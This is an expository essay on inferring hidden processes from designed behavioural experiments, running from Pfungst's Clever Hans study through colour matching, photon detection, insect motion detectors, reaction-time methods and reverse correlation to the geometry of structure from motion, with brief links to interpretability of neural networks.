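# Inferring hidden computations from designed behavioural experiments

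## What it means to infer a hidden computation from behaviour

In some systems, we can observe the inputs and the behaviour but not the process that connects them. Brains are like this, and so, for most purposes, are large neural networks. Psychologists have long studied hidden processes by choosing inputs carefully, recording the responses and inferring what happened in between. More recently, computer scientists have begun to do the same with artificial systems. In *Clever Hans* (1907), an early and unusually complete example, Oskar Pfungst worked out how a horse in Berlin was giving correct answers to arithmetic questions.

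### Clever Hans

The horse, Hans, belonged to a former mathematics teacher, Mr. von Osten, who had spent four years teaching him with wooden pins, a counting frame and carrots. Hans answered by tapping his right forefoot. When asked for two fifths plus a half, he tapped 9 and then 10. He also listed the factors of 28, spelled words from a numbered table of letters, and answered strangers when von Osten was away. In September 1904 thirteen men, including a circus manager, a zoo director and a physiologist, came to look for trickery. One watched von Osten's head, another his eyes, and others his hands. They found no signal and signed a statement ruling out both deliberate signs and unintentional signs of any familiar kind.

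That left many explanations. Some observers credited Hans with real concepts of number, others with an enormous rote memory. Sceptics suspected secret signals from a hat, a coat or a hand in the carrot pocket. Other proposals involved whispers, smell and a supposed radiation from the working human brain. All of these could explain a correct answer, so more correct answers could not help observers choose between them.

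Pfungst, working with the psychologist Carl Stumpf, first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. If Hans was calculating, the questioner's ignorance should have made no difference. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so nobody but Hans could know the sum. They then immediately repeated the problem with the answer known. Mixing the two conditions ruled out a tired or sulky horse as the explanation for the failures.

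| Task | Questioner did not know the answer | Questioner knew the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tap the numeral shown on a card | 8% correct (49 tests) | 98% correct (42 tests) |
| Find a named word in a row of placards | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Add two whispered numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |
| Count the balls on a frame | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

So Hans depended on something from the people around him, and it had to come while the horse was tapping. It could not have come with the question, because Pfungst got equally good answers when he asked nothing aloud and did not even say the question to himself.

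Pfungst fitted Hans with large blinders to find out which sense he was using. In the 35 tests where Hans certainly could not see the questioner, he got two right, or 6%. In 56 tests the questioner stepped forward into view, and Hans scored 89%. Since he wore the blinders in both conditions, discomfort cannot explain the failures. In an earlier attempt with smaller blinders, Hans strained to see round them, and in 39 of 108 tests nobody could tell whether he had succeeded. He scored 72% on these doubtful tests, against 24% when he was clearly unsighted. The blinders' partial failure could have reversed the conclusion, because von Osten counted the doubtful tests as unsighted. That would have put the unsighted score at a little over half and made vision look unnecessary.

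Pfungst then found the signal by watching von Osten closely. After setting a problem, a questioner leaned slightly forward to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the expected number, the questioner's head jerked up slightly and involuntarily, and Hans stopped. Doubters objected that the jerk might follow the horse's last movement instead of prompting it. Stop-watch timings supported Pfungst when he or another practised questioner questioned Hans, but in two of the six series with von Osten, whose movements were the slightest, the horse's movement more often came first.

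Pfungst settled the matter by making the movements on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for 3 plus 4, held still until 14, and Hans tapped 14. These trials also answered a defence that the earlier ones had not ruled out. Von Osten's circle held that the horse could sense when a questioner didn't know the answer and lost respect for him. Here the questioner knew the answer, and Hans still tapped a wrong number, stopping when the questioner raised his head.

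The same account also explained details it was not designed to explain. Hans's mistakes were typically off by one, as a slightly early or late jerk would produce. He tapped faster for large numbers because questioners leaned further forward when they expected a long wait. His accuracy held until the questioner was about three and a half metres away, then fell steeply, reaching zero beyond four and a half metres. Von Osten helped with most of the distance tests, believing they measured the horse's hearing.

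### The method in three steps

To infer a hidden computation from behaviour, an experimenter lists the processes that might be producing the behaviour, finds an input for which they would produce different responses, and presents it to see which response occurs. *Strong Inference* (Platt, 1964) describes this as a general procedure for science, to be repeated on the remaining hypotheses. It traces the procedure to Francis Bacon, who called the deciding observations "Instances of the Fingerpost" after the signposts at forks in a road. Pfungst repeated the procedure to find out whether Hans needed help at all, then when the help came, which sense received it, and which movement conveyed it.

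Platt held that any conclusion other than an exclusion is insecure. But excluding some hypotheses supports the remaining one only if the list was complete. The commission of 1904 excluded only deliberate signals and unintentional ones of the kinds already known, yet many people took its statement to mean that Hans could think. Unintentional signals of an unknown kind were still possible. Stumpf, who had signed the statement, thought they were, but he expected some kind of faint whisper because he could not believe that a horse would see movements that a circus manager had missed.

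The later investigation began by asking a broad question, whether Hans could answer when the questioner did not know the answer. Testing this did not require anyone to have guessed the signal, so gaps in anyone's list of hypotheses did not undermine it. The test separated all the possibilities in which the horse could manage alone from those in which he could not, and the narrower hypotheses came afterwards. When a list of hypotheses is likely to have gaps, starting with a broad question seems better than testing one favourite against another.

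The inputs used here are *diagnostic stimuli*, chosen because rival hypotheses about the internal process predict different responses to them. Which input to choose depends on which hypotheses are being compared. A whispered pair of numbers can distinguish calculation from reliance on a knowledgeable human, but not reliance on sight from reliance on hearing, since the sight and hearing hypotheses both predict failure.

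### Why a score is not enough

Grading Hans's answers would not have revealed how he produced them. When the questioner knew the answers, Hans scored between 90 and 100% in every series, and experienced educators placed him at the level of a child of 13 or 14. Harder problems would not have exposed him, because their difficulty played no part in how he answered. His score accurately predicted how he would do under the same conditions, but not that it would fall from 98% to 8% when the questioner could not see the card.

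In artificial intelligence, a *benchmark* is a standard set of tasks on which researchers compare systems by their scores. Taylor and Taylor (2020), in *Artificial cognition*, call benchmarking indispensable for engineers who want the best product, but object to using it as a form of explanation. A new model may beat its predecessors for reasons unrelated to the innovation its inventor credits. An experiment, in their sense, is designed to rule out an explanation by controlling everything except the one factor on which that explanation and its rivals disagree.

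Barrett and Ritter (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks using Cognitive Psychology*, give a small example from artificial networks that had learned to label new objects after seeing one example of each. The experimenters used a test from research on children. They showed a network a probe object, a second object of the same shape but a different colour, and a third of the same colour but a different shape, then recorded which of the other two the network gave the same label as the probe. The networks generally chose the object with the same shape, but the strength of that preference varied with the random seed of the training run. Networks with very different preferences did equally well at the labelling task, so measuring their accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

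An average score also may not show who is responsible for it. In the first half of Pfungst's own sessions as questioner, Hans gave 2 correctly 92% of the time, 7 only 53% and 1 only 49%. In the second half, he gave every number from 1 to 7 correctly between 86 and 98% of the time. Pfungst attributed the improvement to himself, because he had been unskilled at the start and had got better with practice. From the scores alone, it would look as if Hans were learning to count. Von Osten, who already had years of practice, showed no improvement over the same period.

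Scores can still be useful for this purpose. Pfungst's evidence also consists of scores, but he compared two of them, from conditions that differed in only one respect.

### What is computed, and by which steps

A system is *opaque* if an observer can record its inputs and outputs but cannot read its internal process directly, because the system is closed or too complex. Its *input-output function* specifies which output it gives for each input, regardless of the process that produces it. Its *algorithm* is the sequence of internal steps and representations it uses to compute that function.

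The study of vision did much to popularise the distinction between function and algorithm. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) argued that a full understanding of any information-processing device has three levels. The top level, computational theory, states what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. A cash register adds, and addition is right because buying nothing should cost nothing and the order of the goods should not change the total. The middle level gives the representation and the algorithm, such as decimal digits added from the right with carrying. The bottom level is the physical realisation, which can differ between devices that use the same algorithm. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the cash register, and Marr mentions a standard noughts-and-crosses program that ran on a machine made of wooden construction toys.

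Two methods of sorting a list of numbers can be identical at the top level and very different at the second. Insertion sort takes each number in turn and moves it back past any larger ones before it. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and then combines the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers. Both methods always return the same sorted list, so an observer who sees only the output cannot tell them apart. But insertion sort makes 999 comparisons on 1,000 different numbers already in order and 499,500 on the same numbers in reverse order, while merge sort makes about 5,000 in either case. An observer could therefore time the sorting of an ordered list and a reversed one and see whether the times differ greatly. The two lists serve as diagnostic stimuli, but only on the assumption that more comparisons take more time.

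Marr thought behavioural evidence was well suited to questions about the middle level, because different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information they need. He and Tomaso Poggio had proposed an algorithm by which the brain might match the images from the two eyes to see depth. Mainly because of behavioural experiments, they concluded that the brain did not use it and replaced it with another, but they kept their account of what the brain was computing. Marr also warned that some behavioural facts belong to the bottom level, such as afterimages and people's ability to match any colour with a mixture of three primaries, an ability he traced to the three types of cone in the eye.

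The input that mattered to Hans was the questioner's posture, and the function he computed was closer to "start tapping when the head goes down, stop when it comes up". His admirers thought the input was the spoken problem and the function was arithmetic. Both descriptions predicted the same taps as long as the questioner knew the answer, so Pfungst needed only to find situations in which their predictions differed. He mainly established what Hans was computing, and from what input. How the horse's visual system detected such a small movement remained unknown. The two sorting methods are harder to tell apart because they produce the same output for every list, so the observer has to look for evidence of the steps in something else, such as timing or the pattern of errors.

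### Closed systems and unreadable ones

In 1904 nobody could have looked inside Hans for the answer. The owners of many commercial AI systems keep the code and trained parameters secret, so outsiders likewise have only inputs and outputs to work with.

A system can also be opaque even when its owner can inspect every part of it. A neural network consists of simple arithmetical operations whose numerical settings, called parameters or weights, are adjusted during training. The owner can print them all out, but Taylor and Taylor calculate that for some image-classifying networks, fifty years would not be enough to read the full list. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) considers much larger systems, with hundreds of billions of parameters. The main obstacle, though, is that a complete description at Marr's bottom level may not provide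 one at the middle level. As He and colleagues point out, biologists have mapped all the neurons and connections of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, but the map by itself did not explain how the worm's nervous system produces its behaviour.

Behavioural evidence deserves different degrees of trust in the two situations. With a closed system, a claim about the algorithm rests on behaviour alone. With an open but unreadable one, behaviour can suggest what to look for, and an investigator can then search the internals for it or alter them and see whether the responses change as predicted. Being clear about which level a claim belongs to also becomes more important. He et al. use grammar in a language model as an example. The claim that the model completes sentences grammatically is about its function. The claim that it first locates the subject, then works out whether it is singular or plural, and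 then chooses the verb to match is about its algorithm, and correct verbs alone do not establish it.

Behavioural experiments always support claims of the first kind more easily than claims of the second. For some classes of system, there are even proofs that no set of responses, however large, would single out one algorithm. Yet Marr and Poggio abandoned an algorithm because of how people responded to images, apparently with good reason. The question of when a pattern of responses justifies a claim about the steps inside is therefore practical as well as philosophical.

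## The premises that connect a response to a process, and the classic designs

Every inference from behaviour to an internal state or process depends on at least one *linking premise*, an assumption that connects the behavioural result to the claim about the internals. Experimenters often leave these premises unstated. Reaction times, for example, cannot show that one internal step finished before another began without a further assumption, however many are collected. Similarly, an observer who tells two sorting methods apart by timing them has to assume that more comparisons take more time. That assumption would fail on a machine that held back every answer until ten seconds had passed, so timing could not distinguish the methods there.

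### From sensations to signals

The physiologist Giles Brindley stated such a premise for vision in *Physiology of the Retina and Visual Pathway* (1960). He proposed that whenever two stimuli send physically indistinguishable signals from the sense organs to the brain, the sensations the subject reports must also be indistinguishable. Morgan, Melmoth and Solomon (2013), in *Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods*, treat this as a usable version of Thomas Henry Huxley's idea that thought may be a function of the brain in the mathematical sense, so that one brain state never goes with two different perceptions. Nobody can test Huxley's version because nobody can tell when two entire brain states are identical, whereas signals from the eye are easier to control.

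The contrapositive of this premise is more useful. If someone can tell two stimuli apart, the signals must differ, and at least one neuron somewhere must respond differently to them. But two stimuli that look the same may still produce different signals in the eye, because the difference may be lost later in visual processing. Morgan and colleagues mention central achromatopsia, a loss of colour vision caused by brain damage. Someone with this condition may see a red and a green as the same grey even though the cells in their eyes respond differently to the two.

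The psychologist Davida Teller catalogued such premises in *Linking Propositions* (1984). A later review of brain recordings, *Linking perception to neural activity as measured by visual evoked potentials*, is organised around her five classes. Brindley's premise belongs to the class she called Identity. At the other end is Analogy, the premise that neurons explain a perception if a graph of their responses has the same shape as a graph of perceptual judgements. This is easy to believe but hard to justify, because many unrelated things produce curves of the same shape. Movshon's *Three comments on Teller's "bridge locus"* (2013) quotes a passage in which Teller describes the testable premises as claims that people have a particular perception whenever certain well-studied neurons are in certain states.

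### Matching and describing

Brindley also divided observations by how well a premise of this kind supports them. In a Class A observation, the subject only has to tell stimuli apart, or tell a stimulus from nothing. These observations rest on the premise that a perceptible difference requires a neural one. All other observations are Class B, such as judging which of two equal lines looks longer, whether a yellow looks pure or whether a moving object looks rigid. They have no equally clear premise, because we can know that a line looks longer without knowing what kind of neural difference corresponds to that.

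Morgan and colleagues credit John Mollon with a rough test for the distinction, in which an observation is Class A if a pigeon could learn the task from rewards alone. A pigeon could learn to peck at the longer of two lines. But if it then pecked at the Müller-Lyer line with outward-pointing fins, which looks longer to people, the experimenter would have learned very little, because the bird might have been pecking at the figure with the larger outline all along.

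The same experiment can yield both kinds of evidence. Suppose an observer judges whether the middle of three dots lies above or below the line through the outer two. Plotting the proportion of "above" answers against the middle dot's true position gives a rising curve. Its steepness measures how finely the observer can discriminate, which is Class A evidence. Its midpoint is the position at which the observer is equally likely to give either answer, and a shift in the midpoint is Class B evidence. Morgan and colleagues ran this task twice, the second time telling observers to answer "up" whenever they were unsure. The curve moved sideways and its steepness stayed the same. Only the rule for guessing had changed, yet experimenters often take this pattern as evidence that something has altered perception.

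A better design can remove much of the ambiguity. Staring at a moving pattern makes later motion in the same direction look slower, and Morgan tested whether this effect weakens when the observer's attention is elsewhere. His observers watched two patches drift in opposite directions, then judged which of two test patches in the same places moved faster. The directions of the test patches varied randomly among the four combinations of left and right. No simple guessing rule, such as favouring the top patch, would produce consistent slowing across all four. The observers did show consistent slowing, and a demanding task elsewhere on the screen did not change it.

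### Three numbers for every colour

Colour matching is Class A evidence at its best. An observer looks at a disc divided in half. One half shows a test light, and the other a mixture of three fixed lights, the primaries, whose intensities the observer can adjust. With suitable primaries, a person with ordinary colour vision can make the halves indistinguishable for any test light, provided that they may sometimes add one of the primaries to the test side instead. Two primaries are not enough. The matched lights can have entirely different spectra, that is, different amounts of energy at each wavelength. They are *metamers*, physically different stimuli that a system treats as the same. (Researchers now make metamers for artificial networks too.)

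The matches also behave linearly. Doubling the intensity of both halves preserves a match, and so does adding the same light to both. This would happen if the eye reduced each spectrum to three weighted sums and discarded everything else. A light can be written as a column of numbers *x*, its energy in each of *n* wavelength bands. The matrix *C* has three rows, one for each type of receptor, and *n* columns giving each receptor's sensitivity in each band. The eye's response is then *r* = *Cx*. Two lights *a* and *b* match when *Ca* = *Cb*, or equivalently *C*(*a* − *b*) = 0. The differences between metamers therefore make up the *null space* of *C*, the set of columns that *C* turns into zeros. If the three rows are independent, this space has *n* − 3 dimensions, so with many wavelength bands there are many ways to change a light without changing its colour.

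Four bands and some invented sensitivities are enough to show this.

| | Blue | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-wave receptor | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle-wave receptor | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Long-wave receptor | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Light A | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Light B | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Multiplying a receptor's row by a light's row, band by band, and adding the products gives that receptor's response. Light A produces responses of 7, 16 and 13, and so does light B, although it differs from A in every band. The difference B − A is (1, −2, 2, −1), and every column in the null space is a multiple of it. Adding one and a half times this difference to A gives (3.5, 0, 4, 0.5), a mixture of blue, yellow and red primaries that matches A without any green. Matching pure green, (0, 1, 0, 0), with the same primaries would take (0.5, 0, 1, −0.5). A light can't contain a negative amount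 of red, so the observer gets the two halves to match by adding half a unit of red to the green side instead.

Matching thus shows how many numbers survive and which differences between lights are lost, but not what the three numbers are. A second eye might send the brain the short-wave response, the sum of the other two responses and the difference between them. Lights A and B would both give it 7, 29 and −3, and it would produce exactly the same matches as the first eye. So would any reversible mixing of the three rows. In the nineteenth century, followers of Thomas Young believed in three kinds of receptor and followers of Ewald Hering believed in opposed pairs of colours, and both groups could therefore accept the matching results.

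In 1964 two American groups directly measured light absorption in single cones, the receptors for daylight vision. William Marks, William Dobelle and Edward MacNichol, and separately Paul Brown and George Wald, passed a narrow beam of light through each cone and measured how much it absorbed at each wavelength. The cones fell into three types, with absorption peaks near 445, 535 and 570 nanometres in the first group's measurements. Two decades later Denis Baylor, Brian Nunn and Julie Schnapf recorded the electrical responses of monkey cones and found that these predicted human colour matches well. These direct measurements confirmed that there are three cone types and supplied their individual sensitivity curves, which colour matching alone could not provide. Hering was also partly right, since cells further along the visual pathway carry sums and differences of the cone signals.

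### The argument from matched lights, premise by premise

The inference starts from the premise that the observer cannot tell the two lights apart. An experiment can only show that the observer did no better than chance over some number of trials, and more trials or other viewing conditions might reveal a difference. For example, lights that match in a patch two degrees across may not match in one ten degrees across, because a yellow pigment covers the centre of the retina and filters the light there. A claim that two lights are metamers therefore has to specify the viewing conditions.

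It also assumes that the observer would respond to any difference that the nervous system still carried. Moshe Gur and D. Max Snodderly reported an exception in 1997, from recordings in the visual cortex of monkeys. Some colour-sensitive cells followed an alternation between two colours that was too fast for viewers to distinguish from steady light. Failure to discriminate therefore shows that a difference does not reach the response, but the difference may still be present in the brain.

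The loss also has to happen early, but achromatopsia shows that colours can merge as late as the cortex. The best behavioural evidence for an early loss comes from adaptation. After someone stares at a red field, both halves of a matched disc change in appearance but still match each other, except after lights strong enough to bleach much of the receptors' pigment. If the eye sent on four or more signals and a later stage merged them into three, weakening one signal relative to the others should spoil the matches. The matches survive, which suggests that the lights were already equivalent at the receptors. This evidence is good but indirect, and the measurements of 1964 added a great deal to it.

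Predicting new matches from known receptors requires Brindley's own premise, that equal signals lead to equal sensations. Teller and Edward Pugh had described the visual system as a chain of fixed maps, from the stimulus to the receptors, from one stage to the next, and from one set of neurons, the "bridge locus", to perception. Movshon objects that the brain is not much like this. Information can take many routes, because at least two thirds of the possible connections between visual areas of the cortex exist. Neurons are also noisy, and prior expectations affect what people see. The objection matters little for colour matching, because the information is lost before these complications arise. It is more serious for claims about stages deep in the cortex, where an experimenter can rarely be sure that two stimuli have produced the same state.

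### Counting photons at the threshold of vision

Hecht, Shlaer and Pirenne (1942) measured the least light a person can see. They asked observers who had spent a long time in the dark to report very brief blue-green flashes. The flashes fell on a part of the retina rich in rods, the receptors for dim light. To be seen on 60% of trials, a flash had to deliver between 54 and 148 photons to the surface of the eye. That surface reflects about 4% of the photons, the contents of the eye absorb half of the remainder, and at least 80% of those that reach the retina pass through it unabsorbed. The rods therefore absorb at most 5 to 14 photons.

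The flash covered about 500 rods. If seven photons land among them at random, the chance that any two land in the same rod is about 4%. Observers saw the flash much more often than that, so seeing it could not have required two photons to land in the same rod. Reichardt explains in *Quantum Sensitivity of Light Receptors in the Compound Eye of the Fly* that each of 5 to 14 rods must absorb one photon, and the effects must then combine. A single rod must therefore respond to a single photon. A later estimate puts the number of rods closer to 240, which would double the chance of a shared rod but still leave it below 10%.

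Hecht and colleagues also estimated the number of photons in a second way, which did not require estimating how much light is lost in the eye. A dim flash of fixed average strength delivers a varying number of photons, which follows the Poisson distribution, the usual law for counts of rare independent events. Suppose that an observer says yes whenever the rods absorb at least *n* photons. To raise the proportion of yes answers from 20 to 80%, the flash must become about seven times stronger if *n* is 1, but not quite twice as strong if *n* is 7. Light lost in the eye shifts the curve of yes answers along a logarithmic scale of intensity without changing its steepness, so *n* can be estimated from the steepness alone. The observers' curves gave values between 5 and 8, which agreed with the first estimate.

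The second route needs a much stronger premise, that the variation from trial to trial comes from the light and that the eye generates no false signals. H. A. van der Velden had run similar experiments in the Netherlands and estimated two photons rather than five to eight. Horace Barlow suggested in 1956 that spontaneous activity in the retina could explain the disagreement, as *Human Visual System as a Double-Slit Single Photon Interference Sensor* recounts. An observer who wants to avoid false alarms will report a flash only when the signal is well above this background, and so needs more photons than a less cautious observer.

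Teich, Prucnal and colleagues (1982), in *Multiplication noise in the human visual system at threshold*, showed how much caution can raise the measured threshold. When their four subjects were cautious, they needed 127 to 147 photons at the surface of the eye to say yes 60% of the time. The experimenters then asked them to be less cautious. Three of the subjects now needed only 42 to 82 photons, but they said yes on as many as a third of the trials with no flash. The threshold therefore depended partly on how willing the subjects were to be wrong. The conclusion about single rods still holds, because it requires only that the photons be few and the rods many, and fewer photons make it stronger.

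From the late 1970s, Baylor, Trevor Lamb and King-Wai Yau drew single toad rods into fine glass electrodes and recorded their responses to very weak flashes. Some flashes produced no response and others a distinct pulse, in the proportions that the Poisson distribution predicts for single photons. *The discovery of the ability of rod photoreceptors*, a review of this and later work, reports that monkey rods also produce identical pulses in complete darkness, at a rate of about 0.006 a second per rod. That is roughly one every three minutes for a single rod, or three a second across 500 rods. The recordings therefore confirmed both the conclusion of 1942 and the flaw in one of its premises, which researchers had already inferred from behavioural experiments.

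A person may not be able to see a single photon even though a rod responds to one. Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues (2016), in *Direct detection of a single photon by humans*, used a light source that let them identify afterwards the trials on which exactly one photon had gone towards the eye. Their three subjects chose which of two moments had contained the photon. They were right on 51.6% of 2,420 such trials, which on its own is just short of statistical significance by the usual standard, and on 60% of the trials where they felt most confident. The researchers estimated that only about 6% of the photons produced any signal in the retina, so even an *ideal observer*, limited only by the information available, would have scored little above 50%. No individual subject's results were significant. People can probably detect one photon occasionally, but the evidence for this is far weaker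 than the evidence about rods.

### Pairing two flashes

Many insects turn to follow the movement of their surroundings. In the 1950s the biologist Bernhard Hassenstein and the physicist Werner Reichardt used this reflex to study how a weevil, *Chlorophanus*, detects motion. They fixed the beetle by its back and gave it a light straw ball to hold. As the beetle walked on the spot, the ball rotated beneath it, repeatedly bringing it to a fork where it had to go left or right. Its choices measured how strongly it was trying to turn.

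They replaced the moving scene with the smallest part of motion, a change of brightness at one facet of the beetle's eye followed by a change at another. One such pair made the beetle turn, provided that the facets were neighbours or had only one facet between them. The response was strongest when the second change came about a quarter of a second after the first. The mechanism could be inferred from how the signs of the two changes affected the turn. The beetle turned in the direction of the sequence if both places brightened or both dimmed, and in the opposite direction if one brightened and the other dimmed.

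The signs combine as they do in multiplication, where two negatives make a positive and a negative and a positive make a negative. Hassenstein and Reichardt therefore proposed a detector with two inputs, *A* and *B*. It delays the signal from *A* and multiplies it by the current signal from *B*, does the same with the two exchanged, and subtracts:

*R*(*t*) = *A*(*t* − *τ*) × *B*(*t*) − *B*(*t* − *τ*) × *A*(*t*)

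Here *τ* is the delay. Suppose a brightening, which counts as +1, occurs at *A* and then at *B* exactly *τ* later. The first product is 1 and the second is 0, so the output is +1. The reverse order gives −1. If the change at *B* is instead a dimming, which counts as −1, the order *A* then *B* also gives −1, and the beetle turns the wrong way.

This model also predicts responses to stimuli quite unlike the pairs that suggested it. For a pattern of smooth stripes moving at speed *v*, the average output is proportional to sin(2π*d*/*λ*) × sin(2π*vτ*/*λ*), where *d* is the distance between the two inputs and *λ* is the combined width of one light and one dark stripe. The speed that produces the strongest response should therefore be higher for wider stripes. When *λ* falls slightly below 2*d*, the first factor becomes negative, so the animal should turn in the direction opposite to the stripes'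 motion. Karl Götz observed this reversal in fruit flies in 1964.

All of this assumes that turning reflects the summed output of such detectors, and that nothing between the eye and the legs adds further interactions. If the multiplication happened in the control of the legs, the beetle's choices might look the same. The function can also be built in more than one way. In 1965, Barlow and William Levick found cells in the rabbit's retina that appeared to work by veto, with motion in the wrong direction triggering a delayed inhibition that cancels the response. A third design, which filters the image and squares the results, can give the same final output as the beetle model.

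Physiologists later traced the circuit in fruit flies rather than in the beetle. It does compare neighbouring points with different time delays, and later cells subtract the signals for opposite directions. But the fly handles brightening and dimming in separate pathways, with T4 cells for moving light edges and T5 cells for moving dark ones, so no single multiplier handles both. T4 cells also draw on three neighbouring points, not two, and combine a boost for one direction with suppression of the other. In 2022 Lukas Groschner and colleagues described how a T4 cell can multiply approximately, by receiving an excitatory input just as an inhibitory one weakens. The behavioural experiments had revealed the function and something close to the central operation, but not how the fly's cells divide the computation between them.

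### Adding up response times

In the 1860s the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders set out to time a mental act. He gave people a mild shock to one foot and had them respond with the hand on the same side. They took about a fifteenth of a second longer when they did not know in advance which foot would be shocked, and Donders attributed the extra time to identifying the side and choosing the hand. Taylor and Taylor place this subtraction method at the start of psychology's long experience with black boxes.

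Subtraction works only if the harder task is the easier one with a step added and everything else unchanged. Critics soon doubted that tasks meet this condition. For instance, someone who knows which foot will receive the shock can prepare the hand that must respond, so adding a choice also changes how they prepare.

A century later the American psychologist Saul Sternberg found a way to avoid removing any steps. In his best-known task, people memorised a list of one to six digits, then saw a single digit and indicated as fast as possible whether it had been on the list. The average response took about 397 milliseconds plus 38 for each digit in memory. The increase was just as steep when the answer was yes as when it was no. If people searched the list one digit at a time and stopped on finding a match, they would check about half of it before a yes, and the slope for yes answers should be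 about half as steep. Sternberg concluded that they checked the whole list every time. (Comparisons made in parallel can also produce such straight lines.)

Sternberg's method of additive factors, published in 1969, varies two things at once. Suppose one step identifies the digit on the screen and a later step compares it with the list. Blurring the digit should lengthen the first step, and a longer list should lengthen the second. If the steps follow one another, the two delays should add. If blurring adds 70 milliseconds with a list of two, it should also add 70 with a list of four. If people instead compared the raw, blurry image with each item, every comparison would slow down, and the time added by blurring would grow with the length of the list.

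With practised subjects, a pattern laid over the digit raised the response time by about the same amount for every list length. Sternberg examined four factors: the legibility of the digit, the length of the list, whether the answer was yes or no, and how often each answer was required. He tested five of the six possible pairs and found approximately additive effects in each. He inferred four steps: reading the digit, comparing it with the list, deciding between yes and no, and organising the response.

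The inference assumes that each step finishes before the next begins, and that a factor changes the duration of its own step but not the quality of that step's output. Additive times support these assumptions but do not prove them. James McClelland showed in 1979 that steps that all run at once, each continually sending partial results to the next, can also produce nearly additive times.

Brain recordings have given mixed support to the premise that one step finishes before the next begins. Geoffrey Woodman and colleagues (2008) recorded from monkeys searching for a target among distractors. The neurons that launch an eye movement became active later when the search was harder, as expected if movement waits for the search to finish. But Gabriele Gratton and colleagues (1988) found that when people respond to a letter surrounded by misleading ones, electrical activity over the motor cortex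 often shows preparation of the wrong hand before the right one, so partial information was evidently reaching the response stage early. Whether steps are separate seems to depend on the task, so the premise needs to be tested for each task.

### Noise as a probe

Reverse correlation uses random inputs and sorts them by the observer's responses, whereas the designs above begin with hypotheses about which inputs matter. The experimenter shows many fields of visual noise, averages those to which the observer said yes, and subtracts the average of those to which the observer said no. Parts of the image that did not influence the answers tend to average out, so the result shows the parts that did. Albert Ahumada and John Lovell introduced the method into the study of perception in 1971, using sounds. Physiologists had already used a version of it on nerve cells.

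Frédéric Gosselin and Philippe Schyns took this method to an extreme in 2003. They had each observer judge 20,000 noise fields and said that some contained a hidden letter S, although none did. The difference between the average of the fields that drew a "yes" and the average of those that drew a "no" nevertheless resembled an S. Nothing in the noise favoured that letter over any other, so the resemblance can only have come from the observers.

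The method depends on the premise that the observer adds up evidence across the image and says yes when the total is high enough. Suppose an image has three pixels, each randomly +1 or −1, and the observer says yes when the first two add up to more than zero and tosses a coin when they cancel. The yes images then average (½, ½, 0) and the no images (−½, −½, 0). The difference, (1, 1, 0), gives the weight the observer puts on each pixel. If the observer instead says yes only when the first two pixels are the same, both averages are (0, 0, 0), so the difference is zero everywhere, even though those two pixels determine every answer. To find this rule, an experimenter would have to average the product of the two pixels, which is +1 for every yes and −1 for every no. Averaging single points could likewise miss a motion detector like the beetle's, which multiplies its inputs.

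Even a clear result from reverse correlation shows which parts of the input influenced the answer, but not where in the brain they did so. In 2009, Hendrikje Nienborg and Bruce Cumming combined the method with recordings from neurons in the visual cortex. Monkeys judged whether a pattern was mostly nearer or farther than a reference while its depth changed randomly from moment to moment. Reverse correlation on the choices showed that the monkeys relied mainly on the early part of each trial. The neurons' activity also varied with the coming choice. If this was because the neurons were driving the choice, the relation should have faded as the later evidence lost its influence, but it persisted to the end of the trial. Part of the activity was apparently feedback from the decision rather than a cause of it.

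## The geometry of seeing shape in a moving image

An experimenter choosing a stimulus to distinguish rival hypotheses has to know what each one predicts for it. When the hypotheses are about how people see solid shape in a moving picture, many of these predictions come from geometry. Geometry determines which objects could have produced the picture and how much of it an observer must see before ruling any of them out.

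A typical display is a set of dots on a screen. The dots look like a flat, random scatter when still, but people see a solid object when they move as dots on a turning object would. Researchers call recovering three-dimensional shape from the changing two-dimensional image *structure from motion*.

A moving image alone cannot determine the object it shows, because each dot could lie at any distance along its line of sight, and that distance could change from moment to moment. Infinitely many three-dimensional movements therefore fit any two-dimensional one, as Choi, Feldman and Singh (2024) point out in *Perceptual Biases in the Interpretation of Non-Rigid Shape Transformations from Motion*. One of them is the movement physically present, dots sliding on a flat screen, so anyone who sees depth in the display has added an assumption. In *Structure from two orthographic views of rigid motion*,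 Bennett, Hoffman and colleagues (1989) study one candidate, that the object is rigid, meaning that the distances between its points never change. Experiments are needed to test whether people assume this, but mathematicians can work out how much an ideal observer would recover by assuming it. This observer measures every dot's position exactly and knows which dot in one view corresponds to which in the next.

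### How a turn moves the image

In *orthographic projection*, points project onto the image along parallel lines, so an object's image size does not change with its distance. This is a good approximation when the object is far away compared with its own depth. Let *x* run across the image, *y* up it and *z* out of it towards the viewer. The image of a point (*x*, *y*, *z*) is then (*x*, *y*), so its depth *z* is lost.

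Now let the object turn by an angle *θ* about a vertical axis through the origin. The point's height stays the same and its horizontal position becomes *x* cos *θ* + *z* sin *θ*. Subtracting the new position from the old gives the displacement, in the form used by Todd (1998), in *Theoretical and Biological Limitations on the Visual Perception of 3D Structure*:

*d* = *x*(1 − cos *θ*) − *z* sin *θ*

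Depth appears only in the second term, multiplied by the sine of an angle that the observer doesn't know either. For a point at depth 2 turning 3°, *z* sin *θ* is 0.1047, and for a point at depth 1 turning 6°, it is 0.1045. Directly in front of the axis, where *x* is zero, the two points therefore move almost the same distance. At *x* = 1, the first term separates them slightly. It is 0.0014 for the smaller turn and 0.0055 for the larger, so the points move 0.1033 and 0.0991, a difference of about 4%.

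Even this difference does not reveal the depth, because a slightly different object would cancel it. At *x* = 1, a point at depth 1.041 turning 6° moves exactly as far as a point at depth 2 turning 3°. The same trick works for every point of the object at once. Whatever the true turn *θ*, choose another turn *φ* and give each point a new depth:

*z*′ = *z* (sin *θ* / sin *φ*) + *x* (cos *θ* − cos *φ*) / sin *φ*

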